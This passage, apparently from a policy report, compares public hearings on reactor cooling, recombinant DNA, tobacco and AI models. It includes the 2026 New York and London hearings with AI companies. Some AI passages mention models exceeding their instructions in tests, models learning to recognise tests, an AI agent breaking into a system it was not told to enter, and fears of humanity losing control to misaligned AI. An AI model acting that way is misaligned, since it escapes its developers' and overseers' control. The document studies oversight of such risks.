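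*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* treats this as a humiliation, and the industry press agreed. An official's failure to explain the basis for a safety limit is stronger evidence about the AEC than about reactors. It does not prove that the limit is wrong, but it is a reason not to accept the limit on that official's word. Lauben's testimony bore more directly on safety because it identified a particular assumption and how wrong that assumption would have to be.

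The companies could cross-examine too. In August 1972 Kendall defended the critics' 300-page testimony for almost two weeks. An AEC employee who expected him to fail had invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch, but the questioning did Kendall no serious damage. When a lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse asked whether the AEC's staff were better placed to judge reactor safety, Ford questioned the staff's independence. The lawyer then asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more than the two of them about any part of emergency cooling. Kendall and Ford readily agreed that many engineers did, and said their own contribution was that they were free to say what those engineers could not.

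Most of the facts were already in the AEC's laboratories, and cross-examination brought them to the commissioners and the public. The AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, was reportedly upset to learn that the science behind the criteria was in doubt after staff had vouched for it. The economic models describe a different benefit, in which opposing advocates search for facts that nobody has yet found.

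Some people lost their positions after speaking up. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, just before the hearing opened, and Haire lost the safety job after testifying, although officials denied that this was a reprisal.

### The criteria of 1973 and the dispute over them

The commissioners issued their decision on 28 December 1973, with a 140-page opinion. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2300°F to 2200°F (1204°C). A new limit allowed no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness to oxidise at any point. Companies also had to account for swollen or burst cladding in their calculations. Plants already licensed had about six months to submit a new analysis.

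Experimental evidence supported these numbers. Hache and Chung (2001) traced them through the hearing's documents in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*. Hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle. The cladding may then shatter when cold water returns, and the fragments could prevent the water from cooling the core. At Oak Ridge, D. O. Hobson heated pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them quickly and then crushed rings cut from them. Rings heated to 2400°F were far more brittle than those heated to 2200°F, even when a similar thickness of relatively sound metal remained, because more oxygen had dissolved in that metal. The AEC's staff concluded that the temperature limit should be 2200°F. The commissioners noted that the staff and the industrial parties largely agreed on an oxidation limit of 17%.

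Later experiments upheld the oxidation limit for fresh fuel. But Hache and Chung found it inadequate once cladding had absorbed more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen, which can happen when some types of fuel stay in a reactor for a long time. Few people seem to have appreciated the effect of hydrogen in 1973, and cross-examination could not reveal a problem that none of the witnesses knew about.

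People at the time disagreed about how much the new criteria improved safety. Three of the four manufacturers had argued that even the interim criteria were too strict. Kendall called the staff's proposed changes, which the commissioners essentially adopted, largely "cosmetic", because nobody had yet shown by experiment that the cooling systems would work in a full-sized reactor. In a September 1973 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also asked for better cooling systems, whether or not existing designs met the criteria (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1973).

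The government's histories also differ. The one that counts 135 hearing days calls the changes "small but important". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *No Undue Risk* describes criteria so strict that some manufacturers made significant changes to their fuel assemblies and one company closed an old plant instead of upgrading it. A later paper by the commission's staff found that some of the required calculations were more cautious than new data justified. These judgements are compatible. The criteria led companies to change their equipment, and some of the criteria turned out to include a generous margin, but they did not supply the large-scale tests that Kendall wanted. Those came in the late 1970s and 1980s, after the AEC substantially increased its budget for research on emergency cooling.

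The hearing also affected who was in charge of safety. In May 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks. Concern about the AEC's handling of safety contributed to its break-up in January 1975, when an independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The hearing was not the only cause, since the AEC was also losing public trust over radiation limits, heated water from power plants and nuclear waste.

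In autumn 1972, while the national hearing was still in progress, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the hearing mainly to keep the question out of local licensing while the plants were being finished. Whatever the AEC's motive, the hearing's decision came too late to affect whether those plants would be built.

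### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled a similar dispute differently in 1976. Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists transfer genes from one organism to another. Some Harvard biologists feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease, while others considered the danger slight and the research valuable.

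The city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Professors and deans from Harvard and MIT testified, but the hearings were a poor place to settle a question of microbiology. High-school students opened the first one with a song, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. A transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* shows Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, telling its scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were not specialists. Vellucci also said a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, Cambridge Day recounts.

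That night the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, which national guidelines required to be done at containment level P3 or P4, the two highest of four levels. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes this as a "good faith" moratorium. The council later extended it for another three months, and it asked the city manager to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the matter.

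Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research as well as neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this in a letter to the council because it would create opposing camps on the board, and appointed citizens instead (Sullivan, 1976). Scientists on each side could make their case to the board but did not vote on its recommendation, so advocates and judges were separate, as in a court.

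The board recommended that research proceed in P3 laboratories under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with some additional restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. Wald said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Their praise suggests that neither side thought the procedure had been rigged, whereas the AEC's critics thought the AEC's procedure was. It does not prove that the board got the science right.

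The council made the recommendations law in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). By December, a citizens' body called the Cambridge Biohazards Committee was responsible for overseeing the research, and former members of the review board were advising it on how to monitor laboratories (Dahl, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, 1977). Harvard's biology laboratories also installed extensive safety features in response to the concern raised in 1976 (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Professors Suggest New Genetic Research*, 1983).

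These changes were observable, but it is harder to say how much danger they prevented. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that in December 1977 the NIH was already considering whether to relax its guidelines, so the additional restrictions may have added little safety. They also imposed a fairly small burden. The moratorium lasted about six months and did not affect low-risk experiments, and researchers had legal permission to work when it ended.

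### What hearings cost

Delay cost nuclear companies far more than it cost Harvard's biologists. Each month that a finished reactor stood idle could cost its owner millions of dollars, so the AEC had a reason not to wait for the hearing to end. When delay is this expensive, an authority may weaken the hearing to stay on schedule.

Cross-examination can also waste time. During Kendall's testimony, the lawyer for Westinghouse disputed the accuracy of quotations, then set out to test Kendall's knowledge of 24 technical disciplines but only got to the second. Questions like these may hurt a witness's reputation without helping anyone judge a cooling system. A stronger chairman or a limit on each party's time would have cut some of the 125 days, but strict limits might have stopped Ford before Shaw admitted being unable to name a source.

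The critics had spent $200,000 by the time the commissioners decided. Environmental groups paid for the technical work, and Ford and Kendall raised a substantial part of the money themselves. Kendall had inherited wealth but also had a job at MIT, and teaching and research kept him and the other scientists away from most of the sessions. That left much of the questioning to Ford, whom the companies tried to exclude as unqualified. The AEC and the industry had paid lawyers and engineers. The critics still did well because they were unusually able and insiders helped them, but a regulator designing a procedure cannot count on either advantage.

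### Hearings that nobody contests

A hearing works this way only if someone takes the opposing side. American law has required a hearing on certain reactor applications since 1957, even when nobody objects. Congress added the requirement because it worried about secrecy at an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1962 Congress narrowed the requirement to construction permits, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also applies it to two other licences that include all or part of such a permit.

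For decades the NRC used these mandatory hearings to confirm that its staff had examined an application properly. The applicant and the staff presented their case after the review. Uncontested cases had no opposing party to look for experts with doubts, such as Lauben or Rittenhouse, and the public could read the documents but not take part. More recently the NRC held some of these hearings entirely in writing.

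The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* estimates that these hearings took one to two person-years of staff time for an early site permit, which approves a location, and three to four for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. It estimates that applicants spend about the same amount of time. In 2007, an NRC task force recommended that the agency ask Congress to abolish the requirement to hold them.

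Congress had not done so by the time pressure grew to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for certain applications, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to streamline its hearings. In April 2026 a new rule removed hearing requirements that went beyond the Atomic Energy Act. The larger change came on 8 June, with the Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The Atomic Energy Act still requires a hearing but does not define "hearing", so the NRC decided that a public meeting would satisfy the requirement.

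Under the new policy, NRC staff hold the hearing near the proposed site, about 30 days after accepting an application. Presentations last at most an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment and ask questions, and each can speak for up to five minutes at a time. They can submit written comments for another two weeks. The staff answer what they can and consider the comments "as appropriate". The hearing no longer serves as a check on the staff's review. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) notes that the change covers applications already under review.

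The NRC argues that an additional check is unnecessary because promotion and regulation have been in separate agencies since 1975 and its staff have decades of experience. It also points out that the public will be able to speak at these hearings for the first time, and early enough to influence the review. Both points have some force. But a resident who has five minutes to speak and only a new application to work from can't do what Cherry and Ford did with internal memos and months of questioning. The NRC also cites its staff's contact with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a reason no further check is needed, and in November 2026 it finalised a rule changing that committee's role.

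People can still request a contested hearing, in which opponents formally challenge a licence. The NRC proposed changes to these hearings too in March 2026. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that objections filed after a set date would have to meet a much stricter standard, and that the NRC could no longer choose to admit people who lack standing, meaning a direct legal interest in the outcome. The NRC says it has rarely used that discretion. A Senate bill summarised in Congress.wiki's *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* would let the agency issue a licence without a hearing if nobody asked for one.

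Dropping an uncontested hearing may be reasonable, but a licence can go unopposed even when there are grounds to oppose it. In 1971 the notice about Pilgrim received no press attention, and Ford came across it by chance. The critics filed their petition just hours before the deadline. If they had missed it, the licence for Pilgrim would have looked uncontroversial.

### What could be copied for AI

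An AI model may be out of date before a hearing on it ends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, whereas the AEC took 23 months from opening the cooling hearing to issuing a decision. A regulator could avoid this problem by holding hearings on standards instead of individual models, as the AEC did when it set limits for all reactors of a certain type. Those limits, set in 1973, were still in force when Hache and Chung wrote in 2001.

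One such hearing could set a limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions in tests before its developer has to withhold it. Officials could then apply that limit to each new model within days. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI relaxed its standard between cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, but a public limit would have made that easy to check. The limit would need frequent review, because a model might learn to recognise the tests or fail in a way they do not measure, much as hydrogen in old fuel undermined the oxidation limit.

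A regulator would also have to decide what developers may do during a hearing. If they may release models as usual, a ruling could come too late to matter, as it did for the seventeen reactors. Under a complete halt, a developer could lose its market even if the hearing cleared the model. The council in Cambridge paused only the experiments that required the strictest containment. An AI regulator could similarly hold back only a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI has shown that this is practical by limiting GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

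Publishing the evidence is a harder problem. The civilian reactor programme was unclassified, so Ford and Kendall could collect technical reports and show them to anyone. But a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, or detailed results on how well the model helps someone make a pathogen, could cause harm if it appeared in a transcript. A board could hear that evidence in closed session, with vetted advocates cross-examining the witnesses, and publish its findings without the method. However, closed sessions keep out scientists who might spot a mistake, and whoever vets the advocates gains some control over who the critics are.

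Much of the most damaging testimony in 1972 would have been safe to publish even under strict rules. It concerned whether the specialists agreed with the official position, who had edited their reports, and what an executive had read before vouching for the result. Lawyers could ask an AI developer similar questions in public, such as whether the people who ran a test accept the published conclusion and how many less favourable runs the company left out.

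Critics of an AI developer would need stronger powers than the AEC's critics had. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so critics could not have used it to get the memos if a private company had held them. A hearing on an AI developer would therefore depend on subpoenas for documents and for named employees. Those employees would also need protection from reprisals, since Rosen and Haire lost their posts even while the press was following the hearing closely.

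Deciding who has standing to object would also be difficult. A person who lives beside a planned reactor has an obvious interest in its safety, but the harm from an AI model could fall on anyone, and a strict rule might leave nobody entitled to object. A legislature could solve this by naming organisations that may take part and paying their costs, which would also make uncontested hearings less likely. Experiments on dissent suggest that groups that sincerely doubt the developer's case would be a better choice than lawyers assigned to argue against it.

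## Legislative hearings of companies, from tobacco to AI

A legislature can call in almost any company, whether or not a regulator covers its product. It can also question the officials in charge of oversight and change the law they work under. A regulator has to apply existing law, but it can end a hearing by refusing a licence or setting a limit, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for reactor cooling in 1973. A legislative hearing usually ends without a ruling, and members can choose whether to write a report or draft a bill.

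Legislators get much of their power over witnesses from the subpoena and the oath, which makes deliberate lying a crime. They also attract far more press coverage than most regulators. Their power to enforce a subpoena varies. The US Congress can refer a person who defies one for prosecution, and the New York City Council can ask a state court to enforce it. Committees of the British House of Commons can formally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have little power over anyone abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined to appear before one in 2018. That committee still obtained internal Facebook emails by ordering an American businessman visiting London to hand them over, and it published them.

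Questioning in legislative hearings is usually weaker than in a contested hearing like the one on reactor cooling. Politicians ask the questions themselves, often in turns of a few minutes, and the company normally chooses its witness.

### The tobacco executives of 1994

On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest US tobacco companies testified under oath before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives chaired by Henry Waxman. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and all seven said they believed it was not. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health, had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive.

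The hearing also led to the release of some evidence. Members asked Philip Morris to free two of its former scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, from their confidentiality agreements, and its chief executive agreed. Two weeks later DeNoble and Mele told the subcommittee about experiments from the early 1980s in which rats pressed levers to give themselves nicotine. Philip Morris had stopped them from publishing the results and closed their laboratory in 1984.

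On 7 May the *New York Times* began reporting on internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. In one, from 1963, its top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A paralegal had secretly copied the papers years earlier while working for a law firm that represented the company.

| Date | Event | Type of pressure |
|---|---|---|
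| 25 February 1994 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it may regulate cigarettes as drugs | Regulator |
| 29 March 1994 | Lawyers file a national class action on behalf of addicted smokers | Lawsuit |
| 14 April 1994 | Seven executives testify that they believe nicotine is not addictive | Hearing |
| 28 April 1994 | DeNoble and Mele testify | Hearing |
| 7 May 1994 | The press reports on the Brown & Williamson papers | Leak |
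| 23 May 1994 | Mississippi sues to recover the cost of treating smokers | Lawsuit |
| August 1996 | The FDA restricts sales and advertising to minors; the Supreme Court overturns the rule in 2000 | Regulator |
| March 1997 | The manufacturer Liggett admits that nicotine is addictive when it settles with 22 states | Lawsuit |
| November 1998 | The largest companies agree to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years | Lawsuit |
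| June 2009 | Congress gives the FDA authority over tobacco | Legislation |

The hearing can't have caused the FDA's announcement or the class action, because both came first. Mississippi sued five weeks after the hearing, but the state's lawyers had been working on the case since 1993. The paralegal had taken the papers before anyone planned the hearing. The effect of the testimony is harder to separate from that of the leak, because the two came only 23 days apart and the leaked papers made the sworn denials look false.

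The lawsuits produced the largest changes in the tobacco companies' conduct. Under the 1998 settlement, the companies gave up billboard advertising and cartoon characters, and closed the industry's joint lobbying and research organisations. In January 1998, when they wanted Congress to approve an earlier version of a national settlement, their executives told a House committee that nicotine was addictive as people commonly use the word. In 1994, executives had told Congress the opposite. They testified under oath both times, but by 1998 the companies faced state lawsuits and years of released documents.

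The Justice Department investigated whether the seven tobacco executives had lied under oath but brought no perjury charges. Each had testified about what he believed, and it is difficult to prove that someone did not hold a belief. Congress did not pass a law giving the FDA control over tobacco until fifteen years after the hearing.

### Getting the AI companies to attend

The leaders of several AI companies already say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, so a legislator is unlikely to catch them in a denial like the one about nicotine. In October 2026, politicians in New York and London focused instead on the dispute over who decides whether a model is safe enough and what happens if a company gets it wrong.

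The New York City Council met on 5 October as a Committee of the Whole, a rare session of all 51 members. City officials called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, although the California Assembly had held one on AI in August. Council Speaker Julie Menin argued that the city had to act because the federal government was leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. President Trump had signed a voluntary accord with technology leaders the week before.

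Meta agreed to come in late September. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas (Ya Libnan, 2026). Three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team. He was the only company witness whose job was to test models, so he was the best placed to answer the kind of question that had exposed disagreements inside the Atomic Energy Commission.

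Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI company xAI in February, did not attend the hearing. The council had subpoenaed it, and SpaceX replied in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not come, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The council then gave formal notice that it would ask the state Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena. Two days later, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. On 16 October, its senior director of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, appeared by video before the council's Committee on Technology.

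The New York City Council's *Press Releases* describe this subpoena as the council's first on record against a private actor. SpaceX complied only once a court order was likely. The company was worth more than $2 trillion at the time, so a city council that can credibly threaten to go to court can evidently compel even a very large company to attend. But the council couldn't choose the witness. The subpoena had asked for Musk or another representative, and SpaceX sent a government-affairs director.

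In London, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on invitations. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 22 September with ten questions about compulsory safety testing, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to models and training data, and whether executives should be personally liable for releases they approve. The committee asked for written answers in advance and gave the companies until 29 September to say whether they would attend, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* and Infobae. All four sent representatives on 13 October. The committee also heard from four former employees and senior civil servants.

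### Statements: the size of the risk

In New York, Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none gave a figure. Friend said that predicting catastrophic risk is an imperfect science and that researchers don't yet have a rigorous enough basis for precise probabilities. Graham said that Anthropic had spent four years trying to quantify risks, including in biology and cybersecurity, and publishes its view of how likely some of these threats are. Cahill did not want to give an imprecise answer. ABC Color reported these answers, which Menin called "troubling at best".

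People who had worked at the companies were more willing to estimate the risk. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, had written publicly in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

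This difference doesn't show that the companies were hiding a number. Coxon and Hubinger gave personal judgements, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Friend's objection to false precision is reasonable, but it is weaker when the question concerns something a company can count, such as how often a model exceeded its instructions in testing. A company could also say what level of risk would make it stop, even if it can't say how close it is to that level. The 1973 reactor limits were of this kind, since setting them didn't require agreement on the probability of a meltdown.

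Two other former employees of AI companies testified with Coxon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the industry to be more open and to slow development of its leading models. Menin asked how a city or country should weigh safety against the race with China. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, replied that the companies might be building an adversary at home in the form of misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. Turner added that this adversary could one day be more powerful than China.

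According to press reports, the three mostly gave their judgement of where the industry was heading. In 1994, DeNoble and Mele had instead given Congress the results of specific experiments that their employer had kept from publication. Legislators can act on an expert's judgement, but a company can always find another expert who disagrees.

At the SpaceX hearing, Devin Kim, one of the first employees of the company's AI business, told the committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Castillo Madrid had presented SpaceX as focused on safety, and avoided a question about Kim's dismissal. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that Menin said Grok, the company's AI model, had produced sexualised images using her face within seconds, and that she called SpaceX's testimony "not credible" and "unacceptable".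 The council could compare the company's account with an insider's and with a test that anyone could repeat, because the harm was already visible to ordinary users. A council member can't check in the same way whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

Menin also asked who is liable when a model causes death or serious financial loss, and got no direct answer. Friend said that if something is illegal without AI, it is still illegal with AI. That is true of a person who uses a model to commit fraud, but it is less helpful for deciding who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system nobody told it to enter.

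### Statements: whether the rules should bind

The companies disagreed more clearly in London. Liam Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, was more cautious but said some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and supported an international convention. In New York, Dwyer had likewise said voluntary commitments were not enough. When asked directly about a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

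Neither Larter nor Sherman rejected regulation outright. A standard can later become part of a law, and sector regulators have legal powers. But a developer can ignore a voluntary standard, and a regulator for one sector may have no authority over the training of a general-purpose model. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for supporting a law, since it could impose on their rivals the costs of safety work that the two companies say they already do. They may still be right that a law is needed. Both can now be asked whether they back a particular bill, which would test their support.

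Infobae reports that Byrne told *Wired* the hearing was meant to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. Byrne's September letter to the companies had already said that British policy was not "fit for the future". The committee therefore began with a view and chose questions to find evidence for it, though the answers are still useful.

The civil servants gave the most consequential answers. Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, acknowledged that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous. He said it does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

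All of this was already public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described the voluntary arrangements to Reuters in August, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, pointed out that the institute had no statutory power, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. The hearing added plain confirmation from the people who run the system. Eight days earlier in New York, Dwyer had answered a question about outside tests by citing OpenAI's work with the American and British governments. But on de Zoete's account, the British institute could test a model and find it dangerous, and OpenAI could still release it.

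The US government, as well as the companies, can cut off the institute's access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's failure to submit that model may therefore reflect relations between the two governments more than the company's attitude to testing. Narayan said on the eve of the Commons hearing that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers to retain its access, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could require companies to submit their models before selling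 them in Britain, but the US government could still object.

### Promises

Menin asked the four companies to commit under oath to withholding any model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. This was the most precise request of the day, because it would have let someone other than the developer stop a release.

Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. The company had delayed releases before to strengthen safeguards, Dwyer said, and would do so again. This promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement, so the company could keep it and still release a model that an outside group had failed, if it disagreed with the group. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, which is also not a commitment to follow the result. None of the four companies makes that commitment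 in the answers ABC Color reports.

A company has fair reasons to hesitate, since an outside test may be badly designed or measure something trivial, and promising to obey every evaluator would give a veto to people with no responsibility for the consequences. But a company could have answered with conditions, such as which evaluators it would accept or which kinds of failure would stop a release. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week earlier because of its own tests, so it could stop a release, but it was unclear whether anyone outside the company could make it do so.

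In London, MPs asked what the companies would do if the security services or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would check the warning immediately and could pause training, stop deploying the model or not release it. Booth-Smith went further and said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports both answers, and both men's caveat that a developer may be unable to switch off models that other firms host on their own computers.

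Booth-Smith's promise covers models already on sale, whereas Menin had asked about models before release. Anthropic would also be responding to a named group of outsiders, but it would still decide whether the evidence was convincing, and Booth-Smith set no deadline. The promise will be hard to test in public, because a warning from an intelligence agency would probably be secret.

Members of the House of Lords had asked about recalling models at an earlier hearing. They put the question to Sherman and to Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, and neither answered directly, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. The question is especially awkward for a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), as Meta has done, because the developer can't take the weights back once other people have copied them.

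### Laws proposed and laws passed

The New York council was considering ten bills at the time of the hearing. The most far-reaching would ban the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless a third party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Each violation could carry a fine of up to $25,000. The validators would assess safety, performance, privacy and unequal effects on different groups, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. The bill would turn part of what Menin asked the companies to promise into a condition of doing business in the city. Its effect would depend on who chose the validator and what counted as a single violation. A single $25,000 fine would matter little to OpenAI, but the total could matter if each customer counted as a separate violation.

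Other bills in the package would let people sue companies that fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, and would protect employees and some contractors who report AI dangers. Companies would have to disclose certain safety incidents, and city agencies might have to report them within 24 hours. A member of the public whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive 25% of it. This would give outsiders a financial reason to look for violations, which critics of AI companies usually lack. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports that further bills cover the privacy of chatbot data and unauthorised AI depictions of public officials.

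There is no record of the council passing any of the ten by early December. As of 24 November, none of them appeared in the committee calendar for 16 November to 17 December on intro.nyc, a website that tracks the council's legislation. The calendar omitted agendas for the full council's meetings, so a vote on 3 or 17 December remained possible. On 12 November the council did pass a separate law against "surveillance pricing", in which an algorithm uses personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product. That law follows a state bill, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains, and is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

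In Britain, the Commons committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, after the hearing. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and identified ten weaknesses, which SCL sets out:

- no definitions of unacceptable harm or of risk thresholds
- no legal power to gain access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment
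- no compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessment before a high-risk system goes into use
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
- no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment
- too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The missing thresholds help explain why every developer could tell MPs that it would not release an unsafe model. The committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, so each company decides what counts as unsafe. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns, which supports the last item on the list.

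The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, since they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. A developer would need a new assessment when a model's abilities or safeguards changed materially. Companies may share less with a body that can punish them, which is a practical reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI. But a separate regulator would need its own technical staff, or it would depend on AISI to tell it when to act.

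The committee based its case partly on economic growth. Using productivity estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. That argument may appeal to a government that favours light regulation, but it doesn't show that these particular powers would increase adoption, and they could reduce it if they delayed new models.

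The proposed bill can't be credited to the October hearing alone, because the hearing gave the Commons committee more testimony for a case that others were already making. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for an AI bill and a new oversight body. A backbench member had also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several such attempts, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

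By 5 December there was no sign of a formal government reply to *Guardrails for Growth*. The report appeared after 13 October, so the two months that British governments normally have to answer a committee's report had not yet passed. The nearest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out part of a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them.

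Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its proposed principles, humans would stay in control, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. These principles overlap with what the Commons committee wanted. But Burnham proposed to pursue them through an agreement that G20 governments would sign in November 2027 at the earliest, and asked the companies to cooperate in the meantime. The committee had warned ministers not to let international talks delay safeguards at home.

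### Company conduct since the hearings

No developer is known to have adopted the rule that Menin proposed. SpaceX has not publicly tied any change in Grok to its appearance before the New York City Council. Some of the conduct that companies described at the hearings had already happened. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that OpenAI wrote to the council that its safety work can mean pausing training. The company had paused training in September, before the hearing.

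Anthropic made the clearest change. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A delay at that stage is more than a promise, and six weeks is substantial in a market where OpenAI replaced its leading model in less than three months.

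Nothing on record connects the delay to either October hearing. Amodei announced it on the day Burnham addressed the Liaison Committee. Two days earlier, Burnham had pressed him in a private call about the pace of progress, and pressure from a prime minister might have influenced the decision, or at least its timing. But Amodei had already called for slower development in a September essay, *We Must Pace The Frontier*, and Anthropic may also have found something in its own tests. An outsider can't tell which of these mattered without knowing the date of the decision and any test results that led to it.

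## Outside review of safety claims

Politicians at a hearing seldom see the test results behind a company's answers, but outside reviewers can study those results for weeks and publish a judgement. AI developers began to allow such reviews only recently, although American drug regulators have done something similar for decades.

### Drug advisory committees

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company submits its trial data, which the FDA's own doctors and statisticians reanalyse. For a difficult decision, the FDA can also consult an advisory committee of outside specialists, whom it screens for financial conflicts.

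Before the meeting, the FDA publishes briefing papers from the company and from its own staff, who may interpret the same trial differently. Both present their analysis to the committee and answer questions, and patients, doctors and critics can speak in an open session. The members then vote on questions the FDA has written. They vote at the same time so that nobody can follow a senior colleague's lead, then explain their votes for the record. The FDA can disagree with the result.

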